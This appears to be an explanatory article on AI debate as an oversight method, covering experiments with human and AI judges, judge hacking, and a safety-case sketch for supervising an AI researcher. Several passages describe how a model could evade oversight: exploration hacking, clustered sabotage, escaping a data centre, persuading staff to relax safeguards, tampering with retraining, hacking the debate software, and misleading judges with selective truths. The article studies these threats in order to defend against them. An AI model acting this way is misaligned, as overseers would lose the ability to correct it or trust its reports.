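Researchers could score the debates about COVID-19 because experts had already checked the claims. They would have no such verified answer for whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a struggling pupil. Competent experts can also disagree about professional questions, such as whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice.

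Irving and colleagues wanted debate to work for moral questions, but they accepted that someone could believe it works for telling cats from dogs in images and still doubt that it works for ethics. They didn't know whether arguments could correct people's mistaken moral feelings. They suggested choosing a subject on which people answering alone have a known bias, and checking whether the bias shrinks as debates grow from one statement to two or three. This test doesn't need a list of correct answers, as long as people agree that the bias is a bias.

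### Testing debate with people in every role

Irving and Askell expanded this suggestion into a research programme in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They proposed using people as debaters too, because language models in 2019 couldn't argue well enough to debate ethics. They argued that people can stand in for the machines because the experiments study the judge, who will still be human when the debaters are AI systems.

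The people standing in for AI debaters have to be good at debate. If an honest debater beats someone who lies badly, we learn little about whether an honest debater would beat a machine that lies well. Irving and Askell therefore wanted debaters to practise against each other, and researchers to keep those who won most often. Even then, there might be a better way to lie that nobody in the experiment had found.

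They listed nine requirements for the questions, the last two of which are desirable but not essential:

1. The researchers know the true answer.
2. A false answer sounds plausible, and the judge doesn't already know the truth.
3. The debaters know more than the judge.
4. A complete argument for the answer is too long for the debate. Otherwise, one side could simply write out a proof.
5. The judge can check some facts.
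6. Liars don't give themselves away, for example by their tone of voice or slow replies.
7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for reliable statistics.
8. The question touches on a known bias.
9. The question resembles those that people will want AI systems to answer.

The first two requirements are hard to meet together in ethics. If nearly everyone accepts an answer, the judge probably does too, but if people disagree, the researchers have no accepted answer to check the verdict against.

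One of the more realistic proposals in "AI safety via debate" is a debate between two experts, judged by a layperson. The experts agree on the answer beforehand, and one of them then argues against it. The subject could be law, ethics, football or local customs, as long as the judge knows little about it. The paper reports a few informal debates of this kind, all about theoretical computer science.

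When there is no agreed answer, researchers can still test part of a verdict, as with the résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. Choices between gambles offer another test, because psychologists have designed a set that reproduces 14 known biases. Irving and Askell give the example of choosing between $2 for certain and a gamble that pays $1 with a probability of 40% and $3 otherwise. The gamble pays $2.20 on average. An honest debater can show this in one line, which leaves the liar little room to argue, so the example doesn't meet the fourth requirement. Irving and Askell don't mention that someone who takes the certain $2 may dislike risk, in which case a debate that changed their mind wouldn't have corrected a mistake.

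Researchers could also compare a judge's verdict with what people decide when they have much more time. Such a decision is close to what Irving and Askell consider the right answer to a question about values, which is the answer someone would give after learning all the relevant facts, recognising their own biases and thinking for as long as they liked. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to persist even then, and they warn that the concept may not work for real people, whose moral judgements are partly intuition and emotion.

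### Debates about moral questions

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) dropped the first requirement and ran debates on questions without a known answer. They started with 250 moral and causal scenarios and 50 contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their own views several times and in different wordings, and discarded every question on which any model was inconsistent. On the remaining 145 questions, every model debated every other model for three rounds, in speeches of about 200 words, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

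In some debates, a model chose its side after reading a description of the judge. The researchers wrote each description to conflict with the model's own view, such as one of a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The real judge had instructions to be objective. All four models abandoned their own view far more often with such a description than without one. Having an opponent didn't reliably prevent this, since the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate and the other two in consultancy.

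This is a problem for the original rules, which let both debaters choose their answers. If both choose whatever they think the judge already believes, nobody argues against it. A debater could win by choosing a different answer and pointing out the judge's mistake, but has no reason to try unless the judge is open to persuasion.

Speaking second was an advantage. Each pair of models debated 290 times taking turns, and in five of the six pairs the second speaker won significantly more often than the half expected if order made no difference. The exception was o3 against Gemini. Having both sides write at the same time removes the advantage, and Carro and colleagues adopted this format for their 2026 study with human judges.

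All four models were also more persuasive when they defended their own views. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing the models' views, it usually rated the arguments they had made against their own views as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as lying can in people.

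A simpler explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. The four models seem to have ranked most moral principles in the same way, for example putting obeying the law above keeping a promise. If Haiku ranked them similarly, a debater defending its own view was usually also defending Haiku's, and could win with a weaker argument. The researchers didn't measure Haiku's views beforehand, but its verdicts on each question were very stable:

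| Format | Verdicts per question | Average share that agreed with the most common verdict | Share expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debate, taking turns | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debate, both writing at once | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

In consultancy, the consultant argued for each side in half of the sessions, so a judge who always believed the consultant would have scored 50%. Haiku mostly reached the same verdict whichever side it heard, and Carro and colleagues conclude that Haiku's prior beliefs played a substantial part in its decisions. The debaters still had some influence, since o3 had a win rate of 80% against Gemini in simultaneous debates, with each model arguing both sides across the debates.

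Some of this stability may have been reasonable, because many of the questions weren't really dilemmas. One was whether a judge should take a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go, and another was whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications. Keeping only the questions on which every model was consistent probably removed many of the hardest ones. So the experiment provides good evidence about flattery and speaking order, but little about whether debate improves moral judgement.

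### Questions on which people disagree

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) chose roughly 900 questions that divide people for *Arbiters of Ambivalence*. One asks whether doctors should leave one patient paralysed to save four others from paralysis. Others ask whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, or whether parallel universes exist. For most of the questions where they had data on people's answers, they required that no answer had more than 70% support.

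Five models answered the questions directly, and also judged debates between two copies of the same model. They could always give a neutral answer or declare a tie. They were generally most neutral when answering directly, and took sides more often after a debate about moral dilemmas, matters of taste or political controversies. Debate made models more neutral in only a few cases, such as when two Llama models declared more ties on questions about ambiguous language.

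Radharapu and colleagues accept that developers will sometimes want a model to take a side. But if verdicts that take a side were used as rewards, a model would learn to favour one side of a question that divides people evenly, without learning that they disagree. Allowing ties doesn't solve this, since these judges could already declare them.

Radharapu and colleagues also conclude that judges keep their initial position regardless of who debates. They base this on the share of ties, which hardly changed when they used different debaters. This is weaker evidence than showing that the same side kept winning, but it fits the stable verdicts in Carro's experiment.

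### Is a debate like a trial?

When Irving and colleagues announced AI debate, they compared the debaters to expert witnesses arguing in front of a jury. Courts have long had laypeople settle disputes between experts, as when jurors with no medical training decide malpractice cases after hearing doctors disagree. Their 2018 paper suggests studying when legal arguments do or don't lead to the truth, and using the results to design AI debates.

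A lawyer must argue for their client's side, but in the original version of AI debate, nobody assigns sides and both debaters may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues didn't want to reward a model for defending a falsehood, because that would explicitly train it to deceive. Most experiments have assigned sides anyway. Even when Kenton and colleagues let one debater choose its side, the other had to oppose it. The experiments therefore resemble trials more than the original proposal did.

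Another difference is that a debater can win an AI debate by finding a single flaw in what the opponent said. A lawyer can lose one argument and win the case with another, and competitive debaters lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. Without the single-flaw rule, a short AI debate couldn't represent a huge number of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues thought that judges might find the rule unintuitive and need explicit instructions. For example, if Bob makes one moving point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still be tempted to side with Bob.

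The judge's temptation is often reasonable when a decision depends on several considerations. Suppose Bob gives four reasons for releasing a prisoner on parole and exaggerates one of them. The other three may be enough to justify release, and a judge who followed the rule strictly would keep someone in prison because of a debater's mistake. In training, Bob would only lose some reward for the same mistake. Irving and colleagues recommend punishing a misleading debater even when this leaves the original question unanswered, but a parole board has to answer it.

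Trials have purposes other than finding the truth. Suttle and Lillis explain in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) that modern law treats a hearing mainly as something owed to the parties, although the ancient principle was equally about reaching the right answer. A tenant facing eviction should be able to put their own case, even if two AI debaters would present the evidence better.

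### Tests in law and medicine

A hearing is useless if the judge never changes their mind or always sides with the better speaker. Suttle and Lillis tested where AI judges fall between these extremes. They wanted questions on which competent experts disagree, so they chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Models of varying skill wrote arguments for both sides. Other models then read the facts with different combinations of these arguments and decided each case. Because the facts stayed the same, any change in the verdict had to come from the arguments.

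The design also tests whether knowing the law makes a judge harder to sway, since models tend to know more about American law than about English or Irish law. Suttle and Lillis report that hearing two advocates makes different demands on a judge than hearing one, and that this changes how persuadable the models appear. So testing how easily one speaker can sway a model is a poor guide to how it will judge a debate. The experiment can't show which verdicts were right, because the appeal judges themselves disagreed. Its 15 cases also cover very little of the law.

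Other legal research uses real court decisions as an answer key. In *Debate-Feedback* (2025), a judge model predicts how a court ruled, hears several models argue for different predictions, and then predicts again using a check on how reliable their comments are. According to the survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), the reliability check makes predictions more stable. The survey also describes simulated courtrooms in which AI lawyers argue against each other. But a model that predicted every ruling correctly would reproduce the courts' mistakes and prejudices, so an accurate prediction isn't necessarily a good decision.

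In medicine, You, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *BLUEmed*, used debate to look for wrong terms in clinical notes, such as "methotrexate" where the doctor meant "metformin". Their system works like this:

1. Two models read the note. One can consult material from the Mayo Clinic, an American medical centre, and the other material from WebMD, a health information website.
2. Each says whether the note contains an error and names the wrong and correct terms. If they disagree, each writes a rebuttal.
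3. A third model acts as judge. It reads the arguments and evidence from both sources, but not the note itself.
4. A set of fixed rules can overturn the judge's verdict, mainly to remove false alarms.

The system classified 69.13% of 597 notes correctly, compared with the 52% it would have scored by labelling every note as containing an error, since 311 did. It also did better than a single model with access to medical sources and better than debate without them. But the experiment only partly tests judge-decided debate, because the models choose their own positions, and if both independently report an error and suggest a correction, their agreement overrides the judge. The task is also closer to fact-checking than to clinical judgement. Experts had inserted the errors, so each note had a known answer, unlike the question of whether a treatment is worth its side effects.

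For hiring, Irving and Askell proposed an experiment with matched résumés but didn't run it. They noted that employers in the original study didn't know they were taking part, whereas the judges would. Judges who know they are being watched may take more care to be fair. On policy, Radharapu's questions include 100 public controversies, such as whether the DREAM Act, a proposed American immigration law, is good for the country, but the experiment measured whether models stayed neutral, which doesn't help a government choose a policy.

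### Whose values does the verdict reflect?

Personal decisions are the easiest case because the judge's own values are the right standard. If a traveller prefers Bali after hearing all the relevant facts, nobody else's preference matters much. Decisions by an employer, a doctor or an official are harder because they affect other people, who may have different values.

If the verdicts train a model that many people will use, the judges also need to be a fair sample of those people. Irving and Askell mostly discuss one person's values at a time, because they consider even that hard. They can't rule out that training would need tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions. Even a group that large could be unrepresentative. Developers would probably want to keep the best judges, and Irving and Askell warn that selecting them this way could introduce bias. Using models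 instead of people doesn't solve the problem either, because in experiments by Radharapu and colleagues, the models that took the most consistent positions were the furthest from the spread of human answers.

Judges would also have to endorse their verdicts on reflection. Someone who decides within 20 minutes of reading a moving debate may think differently a week later. Researchers could ask human judges again after a delay and show them arguments that the debate left out. When people still disagree, Irving and Askell recommend choosing an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or leaving the question to further human discussion. Delay is usually safe if an AI system is considering something drastic, but it is less neutral in everyday decisions, because an employer who never answers Eve has in effect rejected her.

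Finally, these uses assume that the side with the better reasons is also the more persuasive one. Rhetoric may sway the judge more in a debate about values than in a factual one, because the debate may end with two considerations and no agreed way to weigh them, rather than with something the judge can check. Model judges may also be persuaded by different things than people are. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared how models and people rated more than 600 speeches on controversial topics and found systematic differences.

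An organisation could check part of this assumption without knowing the right answers. It could run the same case several times, switching which side has the stronger debater and which side speaks last. If the verdict always goes to the side with the stronger debater, or to the side that speaks last, the judge is rewarding skill or speaking order. If the verdict never changes, even when one side argues badly, the judge may be ignoring the arguments, and the organisation could save money by asking for the judge's opinion without a debate.

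## Can debate supervise AI agents and AI researchers?

In most of the uses discussed so far, a person hears the verdict and then decides what to do, but AI agents act on their own. They run programs, operate machines and carry out experiments, often for hours before anyone checks their work. The judge in a debate about an agent has to evaluate an action or a finished piece of work whose consequences may appear only later, if at all.

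### One debate per action

Irving and colleagues treat each action as the answer to a question about what to do next. A robot can't plan all its actions in advance, because each one depends on the result of the last, so the debaters hold a new debate for every action. Suppose a warehouse robot has to clear a stack of crates. Alice proposes lifting the top crate, and Bob proposes pushing the whole stack, which is faster. Alice points out a gap in the floor where the stack would tip over. The judge sides with her, the robot lifts the crate, and the next debate is about what to do with the remaining crates.

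The debaters may remember earlier debates, but this shouldn't change how they argue. Because the game is zero-sum, Bob can't gain by conceding a debate now in return for an easy win later.

As with questions, the debates take place only in training, and the trained robot acts without them. This saves a lot of time, because a robot that makes ten decisions a second would otherwise need 36,000 debates for every hour of work. Even in training, developers would need a learned judge for most debates, or would have to hold debates about larger actions, such as moving a crate, instead of every turn of a motor.

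When Irving and colleagues announced the idea of debate, they mentioned a fleet of industrial robots and a computer-security agent but didn't work out debates for either. The rules suggest how these might go. Each robot's route might look sensible on its own while two routes together block an exit, and the opponent would have to show the judge where and when that happens. If the security agent proposes to close a network connection, the opponent might use the logs to show that the connection carries a hospital's backups.

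A security agent may also have the skills to attack the debate itself. Irving and colleagues consider a debater that hacks the software running the debate so that both sides win forever. Its opponent could win by exposing the attempt, but has no reason to once the hack has worked.

### What changes over a long task

Rare mistakes add up over a long task. If an agent gets one action in 1,000 wrong, and the mistakes are independent, a task of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake. That may be fine if the agent can notice and fix the mistake, but not if the mistake deletes the only copy of a database.

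If the debate comes before the action, an agent can learn in training not to delete a database without ever deleting one. But the 2018 scheme has no debates after training, so nothing in it would stop a trained agent from deleting a database by mistake. For irreversible actions, it would make sense to keep holding debates after training and accept the delay. Irving and colleagues describe debate as a source of training signal for complicated goals. They rely on other methods to ensure that a model still behaves well in situations unlike its training.

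Harm can also come from a combination of steps. An agent might create a user account, widen the account's permissions and switch off a log, and have an innocent explanation for each step. A judge who sees only the current step would probably accept all three explanations. The opponent has to connect the steps, so it needs access to the agent's earlier actions and must be allowed to show them to the judge.

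Effects that nobody can observe yet are harder still. A debate about whether a firewall will withstand next year's attacks ends with two forecasts, which the judge can't check the way they can check a pixel in the cat-or-dog game. Training rewards the forecast the judge finds more convincing, long before anyone knows which was right. Simulating the future is only a partial solution, because a debater can pick a convenient outcome that is plausible but unlikely, as with the 100 coin tosses.

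### Judging each step or the whole record

Developers could instead wait until the agent has finished and hold one debate about everything it did. The judge can then see the result, which may be easier to assess than any single step. Irving and colleagues similarly observe that an amateur can easily tell who won a game of Go, but not which moves were mistakes.

| | One debate per step | One debate about the whole record |
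|---|---|---|
| When a mistake comes to light | Before the agent acts, if the debate comes first | After the work is finished |
| What the judge may miss | Harm from a combination of steps | A small flaw that neither debater finds in a huge record |
| What the agent learns from | A verdict on each choice | One verdict on the whole attempt |
| Debates needed | One for every action | One for every task |

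*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, compares debate with process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning. Scoring steps has worked best in mathematics and programming, where software or people can check the answers to many steps. Open-ended work by agents often lacks such answers, so according to the review, it is too early to say which method suits agents better. The review also describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, which is a bit harsh after the 2026 experiments on programs and mathematics but fair for agents.

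### A plan for supervising an AI researcher

The most detailed plan for using debate to supervise AI agents is for research, work that developers may soon depend on agents to do. Christiano, who helped invent debate, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves, and someone would then have to check their work.

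Buhl and colleagues' 2025 plan is a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In it, an AI company uses two copies of a slightly superhuman model. One copy advises the staff but can't run programs. The other works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send this second copy a question, such as how an agent that operates a computer should store information it will need again. It works for about 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, which would take a person a week or two to produce. The developers then reset the data centre.

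The plan combines both ways of judging. Each action gets a debate on a question such as whether it was the right next step, and the developers regularly retrain the model on the verdicts. Unlike in the 2018 scheme, the debates and retraining continue while the model is in use. The finished paper gets a stricter check. According to the longer online version from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where the plan originated, developers train a checker to look for untrue claims, run several debates about the paper, and use the paper only if it passes every debate.

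Suppose a single debate misses a certain flaw 20% of the time. If a paper had to pass five independent debates, all five would miss the flaw in about 1 in 3,000 papers that contain it. But debates with the same judge aren't independent, and a flaw that exploits the judge's blind spot may pass every time. Requiring five passes also rejects more sound papers: one that passes each debate 90% of the time would pass all five independent debates only 59% of the time.

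### The argument, link by link

The argument that this set-up is safe depends on five links:

1. Human judgements, or a model's imitation of them, reliably favour correct answers.
2. Debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments.
3. The model has explored enough in training, so it isn't holding back strategies that would have earned more reward.
4. Continued training keeps errors rare while the model is in use.
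5. The agent can't cause a disaster with the few errors it still makes.

If the first three hold, the training signal is correct, and a model that has learned to debate well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases. That share stays small if the fourth holds, and errors at that rate are tolerable if the fifth does.

Buhl and colleagues expect human judgement to be one of the hardest problems. Judges' random errors should average out during training, but their systematic errors won't, and tests on mathematics may not reveal the systematic errors that matter in research.

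*Tampered ML* (2026) gives some reason to worry about using models as judges. Leading models compared pairs of machine-learning research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. They missed many flaws, and the order of the proposals affected their verdicts. They also favoured specific, conventional-looking procedures, even when those procedures contained the flaw. Real proposals may have several interacting flaws and no sound version to compare them with. However, the models judged without a critic, so the results don't show whether debate would have helped.

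Good judges may not be enough either. Nobody can check the answers directly, so the sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every line of argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each one. Debate is supposed to reach the same result by following only one line. But the full procedure could also be wrong. For example, if a debater uses "safe" to mean "passed the tests" in one part of an argument and "won't cause harm" in another, a judge who sees only one part won't notice. Prover-estimator debate doesn't penalise this trick, but the institute hopes later rules will.

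**Obfuscated arguments.** A theorem about prover-estimator debate supports this link, but it covers only stable arguments, and UK AISI had no evidence that research questions usually have them. The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training will find the right strategies, and Guan and Hou's small models didn't find them. The encouraging results from Kenton's group and from Elasky and colleagues come from much simpler debate formats than the one in the sketch.

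A model could avoid using certain good counterarguments in training to hide them from people, which is called exploration hacking. Training can only reinforce what a model tries, so it would never make the model more likely to use those counterarguments. Developers would see the reward level off and might conclude that the debaters were arguing as well as they could.

One proposed test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence she wasn't holding back. But the test could mislead if Bob, who starts as a copy of the same model, is holding back too. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to guarantee enough exploration, and UK AISI calls this a major gap.

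Even an honest model may fail to learn good strategies. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight, which has tended to focus on the problems whose answers a debate could certify.

**Continued training.** A mathematical argument supports this link. If the training signal is perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows no faster than ρ × k × √T, where ρ is the most damage a single decision can do, k is the number of decisions before the next retraining, and T is the total number of decisions. A hundred times as many decisions can therefore cause only about ten times as much damage, so the average damage per decision keeps falling. The developers have to retrain often enough, and the agent must not be able to interfere with the retraining.

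**Few errors should mean little damage.** The agent could produce false research, hide malicious code in its output or escape from the data centre. The sketch works through only the first of these. It treats every remaining error as if a skilled saboteur had chosen it, so the argument depends on how many such errors sabotage would take. If the error rate is 0.1%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions makes one error on average, and sabotage that needs 20 errors looks unlikely.

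However, an average doesn't show whether errors are clustered. A model could sabotage research by behaving perfectly in 19 runs and making all its errors in the twentieth. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for runs to coordinate, but UK AISI concedes that they might still coordinate without communicating, because they use the same underlying model.

Buhl, commenting online as marie db, called this last link the weakest part of the sketch. She thought it put too little emphasis on the possibility that the safeguards would lapse, for instance because the model persuaded someone to relax them or tampered with its own retraining.

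### Why the argument stops at low stakes

A single error by an agent that controls a power grid or decides whether to release a dangerous model might do so much damage that nobody could learn from it. The fifth link then fails by definition. The fourth fails too, because retraining corrects a model only after it has made a mistake. In the formula, ρ becomes so large that the limit on total damage is too high to be useful. A model that behaves well in training but waits for a real opportunity to do harm would be especially dangerous, since developers might not discover the pretence until it was too late.

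UK AISI suggests two ways to extend the argument. Developers could hold debates about many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, so that training could respond to a bad proposal instead of a bad action. The institute thinks this might repair the fourth link but only part of the fifth. Developers might also find ways to bring out the situations in which a model would misbehave, and use them in training.

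Even without these extensions, a low-stakes argument would be valuable if early, carefully contained systems could do important safety research. One commenter on UK AISI's post doubted that there would be much time between AI good enough to help and AI far beyond human ability. Buhl was more optimistic, and thought other safeguards could handle persuasion and tampering for a while, leaving debate to catch subtler sabotage. Irving also seems fairly hopeful about aligning superintelligence. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), he signalled strong disagreement in August 2026 when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, suggested that current human institutions cannot do it.

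### Is safety research itself low-stakes?

Confining an AI agent to a locked data centre limits what it can do directly, but not what people may do because they believe its results. A paper it writes about how to store an agent's information can be wrong without causing much harm, but one that wrongly concludes the next model is safe to release could lead people to release a dangerous model.

Buhl, Pfau and Irving, who all worked on the sketch, also helped write the most serious objection of this kind. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment without intending to deceive anyone. It also argues that errors in AI-written research would be harder to catch than errors in human work, because training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that people tend to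 miss, and because AI researchers may make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a person. For example, one might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

The biggest difficulty for debate is combining evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals of its own. Suppose each paper had a 50% chance of a reassuring result even if the model were scheming. If the papers were independent, all ten would be reassuring about once in 1,000 such cases. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers share a false assumption that would make all ten reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of being fooled by a scheming model is then about 10%, or 100 times higher, even if the papers contain no other mistake.

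A debate that narrows a dispute to one step could easily miss this, because the problem is in how the papers fit together. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods, including debate, don't handle such correlations well enough. Prover-estimator debate requires probabilities for subclaims in combination, which may be a start. But its theorem allows only a few subclaims at a time, while a safety assessment might draw on hundreds of papers.

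Some of the smaller questions also remain matters of judgement. For example, researchers often study a model they have deliberately trained to misbehave, and someone has to decide how much the results reveal about a different, more capable model. Experts may disagree about this even after a debate has isolated the question. Bowkis and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that breaking up a problem still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often that is true of safety research. They also suggest having AI researchers replace a large body of work with a few new, especially informative studies. People could check these more carefully, and there would be fewer correlations to work out.

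Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about experimental alignment research. He thinks it looks a lot like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. This is a reasonable reply for individual experiments, but as Bowkis and colleagues point out, science often corrects its mistakes slowly. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to give up the idea. A mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model long before anyone corrected the assessment.

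### Other objections and replies

A debate can also reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that debaters may be able to choose which true claims to present, and in what order. They can use that choice to pursue hidden aims without making the verdict wrong. For example, an AI researcher might report only true findings but choose ones that steer a company away from a certain line of work. UK AISI accepts that debates about a finished paper may miss claims that are true but misleading. It expects debates about the steps that produced the paper to help somewhat.

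Another critic, commenting on UK AISI's post, objected that the sketch moves much of the difficulty into exploration. For example, a model might know a secret password that people could check but that it would never find by trial and error. A full guarantee would require training to bring out the password, which the critic thinks is almost as hard as aligning the model in the first place. Buhl and colleagues had already argued that developers wouldn't need to define or detect scheming. They would instead ask whether the model is giving up reward, which is a well-defined question, though not obviously an easier one.

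Debates about new kinds of research could also raise questions unlike any the judges have considered before. In the same discussion, Irving suggested that debaters could then argue about whether people can reliably judge such a question. He compared this to knowing the limits of Newtonian physics without knowing relativity. The model would have to leave some questions unanswered even if it knew the answers, so this approach works only if people can manage without those answers.

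*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI alignment safety cases more generally for tending to justify a system after developers have built it. In industries with long experience of safety cases, engineers use them to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism only partly fits the debate sketch, which includes retraining during use but leaves most of the practical safeguards to be worked out.

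There is still little direct evidence about debate as a check on AI research. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues) reports a November 2026 pilot in which debate brought little or no benefit over a lone judge in finding flaws planted in research code. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on research problems that people solved after a model's training data ended. Because the researchers would know the answers and the model wouldn't, they could measure whether a method such as debate helped non-experts tell good work from bad.

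## What must judges and debaters be like for these uses to work?

Debate can still work when judges make many mistakes, as long as debaters can't predict those mistakes. Suppose a judge picks the wrong side in 20% of debates, at random. An honest debater wins 80% of the time, so training over thousands of debates rewards honesty. Another judge is right in 95% of ordinary debates but believes any claim that cites a named theorem. A dishonest debater who discovers this will cite a theorem every time, so the second judge is far worse for training despite doing better in an ordinary test.

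Judge hacking relies on such errors. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that predictable errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. A recursive debate keeps splitting a claim, as the debate about counting primes does.

### How one blind spot can decide every debate

The danger builds up in five steps:

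1. The judge's verdict is the reward, so training favours whatever wins, true or false.
2. The debaters choose which small claim the judge finally decides.
3. If the judge is predictably wrong about one claim within reach, a debater can steer towards it.
4. The opponent can object, but this helps only if the judge accepts the objection.
5. Training gives the debaters thousands of chances to find such a claim, so an error that was rare in testing becomes common.

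A judge who is wrong about a single number can let a liar win every debate about how many primes there are below 128. Suppose the judge is right about every number in that range except 91, which is 7 × 13 but which the judge believes is prime. There are 31 primes below 128. Alice claims 32, and each time the range is halved, she counts the extra prime in the half that contains 91. Bob correctly disputes the half with the wrong count each time, which leads him to 91, where the judge sides with Alice. If Alice had honestly said 31, Bob could have kept disputing the half that contains 91 and won there.

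Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge is safe to train against. Voudouris and colleagues think it is crucial to look at the judge's worst errors across all the claims a debater could steer towards.

### When does a jury help?

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a diverse jury could reduce judge hacking. If one juror wrongly believes that 91 is prime, another that 87 is, and a third that 119 is, the majority is still right about all three numbers, so Alice can't exploit any of these mistakes. If all three jurors believe that 91 is prime, the jury is no better than one judge, and adding 100 more people with the same belief wouldn't help.

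The table shows the expected number of claims, out of 1,000 possible, on which the majority is wrong when each juror is wrong about 100.

| Jurors | Independent mistakes | Half of each juror's mistakes shared by all | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 28 | 58 | 100 |
| 11 | Fewer than 1 | 50 | 100 |

Three independent jurors cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, which helps a lot if the claims come up at random. But a dishonest debater who can choose among all 1,000 claims still has about 28 that would fool the jury. A jury has to be large as well as independent if the debater searches for its weak spots.

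*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how the variance of a panel's error depends on the number of judges and the correlation between their errors. If K judges each err at rate ε, and their errors have correlation ρ (from 0 to 1), the variance is ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] ÷ K. If the errors are independent, 11 judges reduce the variance to an eleventh of one judge's. If ρ is 0.5, they reduce it only to about 55%, and adding more judges can't bring it below half.

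The study found that the best models shared most of their mistakes. Its best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, and cost three times as much. These models were marking answers rather than judging debates. Choosing models that make different mistakes might work better, but a developer would have to know where each one goes wrong, and that is hardest to find out on the tasks where people need help.

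Carro and colleagues' tests of AI judge panels suggest the same thing. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panels mixed different models and personas, but lowered it slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, when all seven were copies of one model. Because the mixed panels varied both models and personas, it isn't clear which helped. The debaters also had fixed statements to defend, so they couldn't search for a claim that the whole panel would get wrong.

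### Choosing, training and instructing judges

A debater can point out an opponent's mistake and still lose. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had got wrong. Twelve were about artificial logic puzzles, and the judge made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't make use of this. The other 12 debates used questions from a set chosen to draw false answers. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by picking a convenient interpretation.

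Human judges also have biases that debaters can exploit. In the story experiments by Michael and colleagues, the dishonest debater had played to a false intuition in 29% of the debates that human judges got wrong. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests whether rhetoric designed to exploit such biases gives one side an advantage on questions with known answers, and concludes that cognitive biases do compromise debate as a safety method. It also cites evidence that even trained judges are prone to anchoring (being pulled towards the first number they hear) and hindsight bias (thinking an outcome was predictable once they know it).

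Besides majority votes, Irving and colleagues suggested four remedies in 2018 in case ordinary people turned out not to judge well enough.

Some people judge better than others, and in earlier studies, tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted belief bias. Developers could give better judges more weight. Irving and colleagues suggested identifying them with independent tests or by comparing their answers with a stronger signal, such as a majority vote. Using a majority vote is risky because it would also select people who share the majority's blind spots.

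Judges may improve with training or practice. This should help with errors the teachers know about, such as forgetting to check a quotation, but debaters may find other errors to exploit.

People can score higher on science tests when the instructions direct them to knowledge instead of belief. But instructions alone may not protect a judge from a solver that is trained against it. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge that worked without a critic had instructions to "Ignore persuasive language" and to reject solutions that relied on advanced results without proof, because the solver might invent them. The solver still learned to persuade the judge with an authoritative tone.

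If developers know which questions people judge badly, they can avoid using debate for them. Irving and colleagues accept a system that honestly admits ignorance, since a successful lie could be disastrous. Avoiding these questions is the most dependable of the four remedies because it doesn't require better judges, but it rules out debate for some of the questions people most need help with.

### Judges who can follow only a few statements

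Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, this limit does not make debate less powerful, provided each statement can include enough information about what came before.

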